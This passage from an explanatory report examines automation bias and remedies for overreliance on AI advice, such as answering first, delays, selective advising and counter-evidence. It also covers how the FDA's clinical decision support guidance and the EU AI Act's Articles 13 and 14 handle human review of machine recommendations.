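Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three kinds of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with a similar one that contained fewer. A simulated AI suggested a swap. In the first kind, people saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it. In the second, they had to choose for themselves before they saw it and could then revise their choice. In the third, they had to wait about 30 seconds for it to appear. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation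 immediately.

Taken together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance significantly compared with showing explanations immediately. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so hospital staff may press to remove a step that protects them from errors they never notice. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, which means the people least inclined to check got less help from the designs.

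Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that Buçinca's team combined the three designs in its results, which makes it hard to tell how well asking for advice works alone. In their first experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. When they had to ask for the AI's answer, they did so for only 26.5% of the pairs, and they were no more accurate overall than when it appeared automatically. People asked when they were unsure, and then tended to follow whatever the AI advised.

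In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The figures below convert the percentages that Kokje and colleagues report into counts per 1,000 pairs.

| What happened | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Person agreed with the AI and saw no advice | 827 right | 19 wrong |
| Person disagreed, then switched | 58 right | 9 wrong |
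| Person disagreed and kept the first answer | 40 wrong | 47 right |

People made 68 errors in 1,000 when the AI's answer was delayed, compared with 77 when it appeared from the start, a difference that was not statistically significant. Delaying the answer reduced errors on pairs the AI had right from 56 to 40, but raised errors on pairs it had wrong from 21 to 28. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces overreliance but makes people reject more good advice. That fits the experiment in which people had to ask for the AI's answer, but the totals here show the opposite pattern.

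The 19 shared errors explain much of that increase. When a person and an AI make the same mistake, the person sees no disagreement that would prompt a second look. The same would happen with a doctor and an opaque medical network misled by the same images.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. Gali Noti and Yiling Chen, in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), built one that advised people only when it predicted that advice would improve their decision. People made better decisions with this system than when they were advised every time. The sepsis network that marks unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" uses a simpler version of this approach, based only on the patient's data.

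In an invented example, a model is right 95% of the time on the 80% of cases where it is confident and 70% of the time on the rest, which makes it right 90% of the time overall. Hiding its advice on the uncertain cases halves the share of visible advice that is wrong, from 10% to 5%. This helps overall if the operator is right more than 70% of the time when deciding those cases alone, but hurts if she is right only 60% of the time and would have followed the model. It also makes the visible advice less worth checking, because in the starting case of the earlier rule, checking was worthwhile only when more than about 9% of advice was wrong. The system must also tell her when it is withholding advice, or she may take the missing advice to mean that nothing is wrong.

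Stating the model's uncertainty leaves the choice to the operator. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 experiments, in which information about uncertainty led to better decisions than a prediction alone. An uncertainty figure takes only a second or two to read, but it has to be accurate. In Rainey and colleagues' study, the network gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence for one patient with an abnormality. A radiographer who trusted that figure would have been less likely to look again.

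Showing people more numbers does not always help. Some of Kokje's participants could ask for a score showing how similar the AI had found two faces. They asked for it on 12.6% of pairs, apparently mostly when they already doubted the AI. After seeing the score, they became less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two newer proposals. One, a "reflection machine", asks questions instead of giving another answer. It might ask a doctor why the system recommended a diagnosis, whether she has considered a less common illness, or how she interprets an unusual test result. The designers want her to form her own reasons before she acts.

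The other proposal is to display "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the advice. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the data behind a recommendation, for instance that a scan is blurred. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion. If the system diagnosed condition A from a scan, the screen might show blood results that are more typical of condition B.

Counter-evidence of this kind could help both people who never look for it and people who know of it but give it too little weight. For example, a recent satellite image beside the database entry for the Minab school would probably have been more useful than a general reminder to be careful. But counter-evidence can also be misleading. A program that searches for objections to every recommendation will find weak objections to some good recommendations, and operators may reject those recommendations or learn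 to dismiss the objections.

Jovchevski and colleagues recognise that too many defeaters could overload people and that compulsory questions could become a formality. They hope varied follow-up questions would prevent this, and they propose both tools for work without severe time pressure. Their case is conceptual, and a trial would have to count both the errors people caught and the good advice they rejected.

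### Beating the better of the two

Reducing overreliance does not necessarily produce better decisions than letting the machine decide. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

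People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Combinations did worse on decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, although far fewer experiments had tested those tasks. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no clear difference.

To improve on a machine that is more accurate than they are, people have to correct more of its errors than they add. In the face-matching table, participants corrected 47 of the AI's errors per 1,000 pairs but added 40 of their own, so the combination was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the AI alone. A group that overrode the AI slightly more often could have corrected more of its errors and still been less accurate than it was. In the experiment with written reasons, 30% of people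 who saw only GPT-4o's predictions outperformed it, compared with 22.5% of those who also saw persuasive reasons, though this difference could be due to chance.

These averages do not show that hospitals should take doctors out of the decision. Whether the doctor or the machine does better can change from one patient to the next, and accuracy scores count a missed cancer and a needless scan as equal errors. But a design that makes people more sceptical of the machine has to make them doubt it in the cases where it is wrong.

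### How many seconds each remedy takes

Most of these remedies have little or no evidence from people working against a clock.

| Remedy | Time it takes | Evidence under a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Seconds to view, longer to judge the image | None from the trials above |
| Marked path | Less than solving the maze | None; the five studies varied effort and pay |
| Written reasons | Reading time | Worse use of advice with a 30-second limit in the hotel-review experiment |
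| Answering before advice | 14 more seconds per alien, with the timer on | Overreliance of 44%, against 59% with early advice |
| Compulsory wait | About 30 seconds | None |
| Questions or counter-evidence | Not measured | None |

Written explanations can take more time than an experiment records. Marusich and colleagues displayed the text word by word and started timing only when it was complete. The pause averaged about 60 milliseconds per word, so a hypothetical 100-word explanation would have taken about six seconds to appear.

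Answering first has the best evidence for hurried work, and the alien experiment gives a rough estimate of the time it takes. Two in five of that AI's recommendations were imperfect, so 15 points less overreliance means accepting about one fewer imperfect recommendation in every 17 cases. At 14 extra seconds per case, avoiding each one takes about four minutes. A pathologist might accept that delay, but a dispatcher could not. She has usually begun to form her own view of a call before an alert appears, though, so she gets some of the benefit without added delay.

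A compulsory 30-second wait would matter little for most sepsis alerts, but it would use up nearly all of the 35 seconds between a TCAS instruction and a collision. If it delayed the shock in a cardiac arrest by 30 seconds, it would cut the chance of survival by about 5% at the rate quoted earlier. Designers should therefore set the length of a pause to suit each decision, and leave it out where a practised response has to start at once.

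The length of the pause can also vary from case to case. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues gave people more time when the AI was unsure and less when it was confident. This improved decisions when the AI was both unsure and wrong. It would not have helped with the X-ray that the network misread with 99.3% confidence, because that case would have received the least time.

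## US and EU rules on human review of machine advice

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union both want professionals to be able to question a machine's advice. In the US, some medical software is exempt from regulation as a device if a health professional can review the basis of its recommendations. The EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of systems it classes as high-risk to build them so that people can oversee them.

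### The American exemption

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. A company can sell exempt software without first asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it. The exemption, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, has four conditions, which the FDA calls criteria:

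1. The software does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

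Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a medical device. Networks that analyze chest X-rays, mammograms or pathology slides fail the first and remain devices, however well their output is explained. The exemption therefore matters mainly for programs that work from a patient's records. The fourth criterion concerns the maker's intent, so a company can meet it without proving that doctors actually review the software's recommendations.

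### Automation bias in the FDA's guidance

The FDA interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. In the September 2022 version, it used automation bias to narrow the third criterion. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a recommendation without thinking when they see a single answer instead of a list, and that a person in a hurry has no time to consider other information. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or that supported a time-critical decision, therefore counted as directing the professional's judgement instead of supporting it. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the fourth criterion, because the professional was unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

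BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports that Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, objected that the time-critical test went beyond the statute. He had a good case on the third criterion, which does not mention time. His case is weaker on the fourth, because review takes time. A critic could answer that Congress dealt with this in another part of the statute, which lets the government bring exempt software back under regulation if it is likely to do serious harm. One factor to consider is whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its recommendations. But the government must then publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment, which it does not have to do when it reinterprets a criterion in guidance.

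The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency removed the time-critical condition from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. The first release kept a sentence about urgency under the third criterion, which National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The FDA deleted that sentence in a corrected version on 29 January (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

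The move changes little for urgent software, because failing one criterion is enough to make software a device. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), did not consider it a fundamental shift toward deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), thought the changes were more than minor and found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment.

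The guidance also still includes automation bias, now as a reason to consider urgency and the level of automation under the fourth criterion. The FDA states as fact that urgency increases the bias, citing a 2004 conference paper by the engineer M. L. Cummings. Timed experiments since then have had mixed results on this, but there is better evidence that people correct a machine less well when hurried, and that is enough to justify treating urgent software more strictly.

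### One recommendation instead of a list

The more important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another predicts the risk of future heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If that program predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it, because a doctor would have too little time to review the prediction.

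This relaxes the rules for a kind of advice that the FDA had linked to automation bias in 2022. Parasuraman and Manzey also thought the bias was more likely when a machine recommends a specific action. National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge that only one option is appropriate. A program that misjudges a patient may leave out a suitable antibiotic, and the doctor would see only one name, with nothing to suggest a mistake.

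### A stroke alert and two lists of drugs

The FDA's examples in the table show how the test works. The first program searches a patient's medical information for signs of a stroke and alerts staff. The second lists cholesterol-lowering drugs that suit the patient, and the third ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies.

| Criterion | Stroke alert | Cholesterol drugs | Depression treatments |
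|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No image or signal analysis | Met | Met | Met |
| 2. Uses medical information | Met | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports a recommendation | Not met: one specific diagnosis | Met: a list of options | Met: a ranked list |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Not met: too little time | Met if the maker supplies the basis | Not met: the basis is incomplete |
| Result | Device | Exempt if the fourth is met | Device |

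The leniency for single answers does not apply to the stroke alert, because the alert also fails the fourth criterion. If it analysed the brain scan instead of a radiologist's report, it would fail the first as well. The FDA puts sepsis alerts in the same group.

The depression program is not exempt, even though the doctor has plenty of time and knows which facts about the patient it used. It does not give her the full study reports, show which studies best match her patient or display the drugs' warnings. Its maker could add all of this, and the FDA describes a similar program for cancer drugs that is exempt because it includes these things. Adding documents would not help the stroke alert qualify, because a hurried doctor would only have more to read.

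An opaque model can meet the fourth criterion in principle. The FDA asks for a plain-language account of the inputs, the general method, the data and the validation results, whether or not the software is complex or proprietary, and the method can be machine learning. In another FDA example, a program recommends follow-up after a mammogram using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA considers this program a device, partly because the doctor cannot find out how the cases were divided among the sites or which variables mattered most for her patient.

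Information about the sites would help someone who knew that X-ray networks can learn to recognise the hospital. The list of important variables is harder to supply for a deep network, because it would normally come from a post-hoc explanation that may not match the network's calculation. A company could satisfy the guidance with such a list and still leave the doctor with a poor way of catching errors.

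### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats some AI in products that already need safety approval as high-risk, along with AI for a list of sensitive uses. The list includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls, so a system like Copenhagen's would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

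- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 13 requires the provider to give instructions to the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people and the data used to train and test it. A hospital could use this information to warn its doctors that a network does badly on portable X-rays. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign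 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules do not ban opaque models. Overseers must understand what a system can and cannot do, which is possible without following its calculation, and the provider must describe tools for explaining the output only if the system has them. The Act also sets no minimum time for a review. Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and overseers must be given the abilities listed in Article 14 only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could therefore reasonably argue that a dispatcher needs only a quick way to dismiss an alert.

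US law keeps stroke-alert software under FDA supervision because the doctor may have no time to check an alert. EU law regulates high-risk alerts whether or not the doctor has time to check them, and it requires the provider to enable the doctor to oversee them.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm a person is who he claims to be, so it would not apply to an officer using one to compare a traveller with his passport.

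Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer would miss three false matches in ten. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 9% of the false matches. But a computer's false matches tend to be people who look alike, so both reviewers may well miss the same ones. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, although they worked side by side rather than separately. The Act's requirement for separate checks is a sensible precaution, provided the second reviewer does not see the first one's answer.

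National or EU law can waive the requirement for two checks in police, migration, border control and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### When the rules apply, and to whom

Most of the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as emergency calls and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under existing safety laws, the group in which the 2024 Act placed medical devices. As of October 2026, these articles do not yet bind anyone, so there are no results to judge them by.

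The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Articles 13 and 14 would therefore not apply to targeting software such as Lavender or Maven, even if an EU country used it. Military policies on human judgement, such as the Pentagon's, are separate from the Act.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, since they often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, because a person is supposed to catch the errors.

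The first objection applies to Article 14's approach to automation bias. The article requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but awareness is a modest remedy, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after she had explained the bias to them. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), add that the bias depends on the design and the setting, which the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address. A provider can print a warning in the manual, but it does not decide how many cases an overseer must review per hour.

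Oversight rules can also move blame to the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, although she had little control over what happened. A rule that lets her override the system makes it easier to blame her, because investigators can always ask why she didn't. The American paramedic who expected to be held liable for an AI's wrong protocol was worried about this kind of blame.

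Defenders of human oversight can reply that imperfect review still prevents harm. Intensive-care doctors rejected most unsafe doses in simulation, and officials reportedly called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. Review also keeps someone answerable. A patient or suspect can ask that person to explain and reconsider the decision, and the person can consider facts the machine never received.

That reply is convincing where the reviewer has time and independent evidence, as those doctors and officials did, but it does not support relying on a reviewer who has neither. A doctor can also be answerable for her decision without being to blame for the system's design, so a hospital can require her to explain the decision while it remains responsible for the software it bought and the time it gave her. Green does not want to remove people from decisions either, but he would require agencies to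 show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit that evidence to public review.

### Tests that regulators require

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch. The FDA writes only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Under the AI Act, providers must test high-risk systems and include an assessment of the oversight measures in their technical documentation. They could do both without showing an overseer a wrong output. In 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write a standard on human oversight, which could include a test of whether overseers catch wrong outputs.

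A US regulation requires makers of medical image analysers, software that marks suspicious areas on images such as mammograms, to show that people reading the images perform better with the software than without it. This tests the person and the machine together, which is more than most oversight rules require. But an average improvement can hide worse performance on the cases the software gets wrong, as the mammogram experiments suggest, so regulators would also need to see the results for those cases separately.

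A more direct test would be to plant known errors, as in the exercise for target lists, and count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct recommendations they reject. It would need a fair number of errors, because if reviewers caught 24 of 30, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 63% to 90%.
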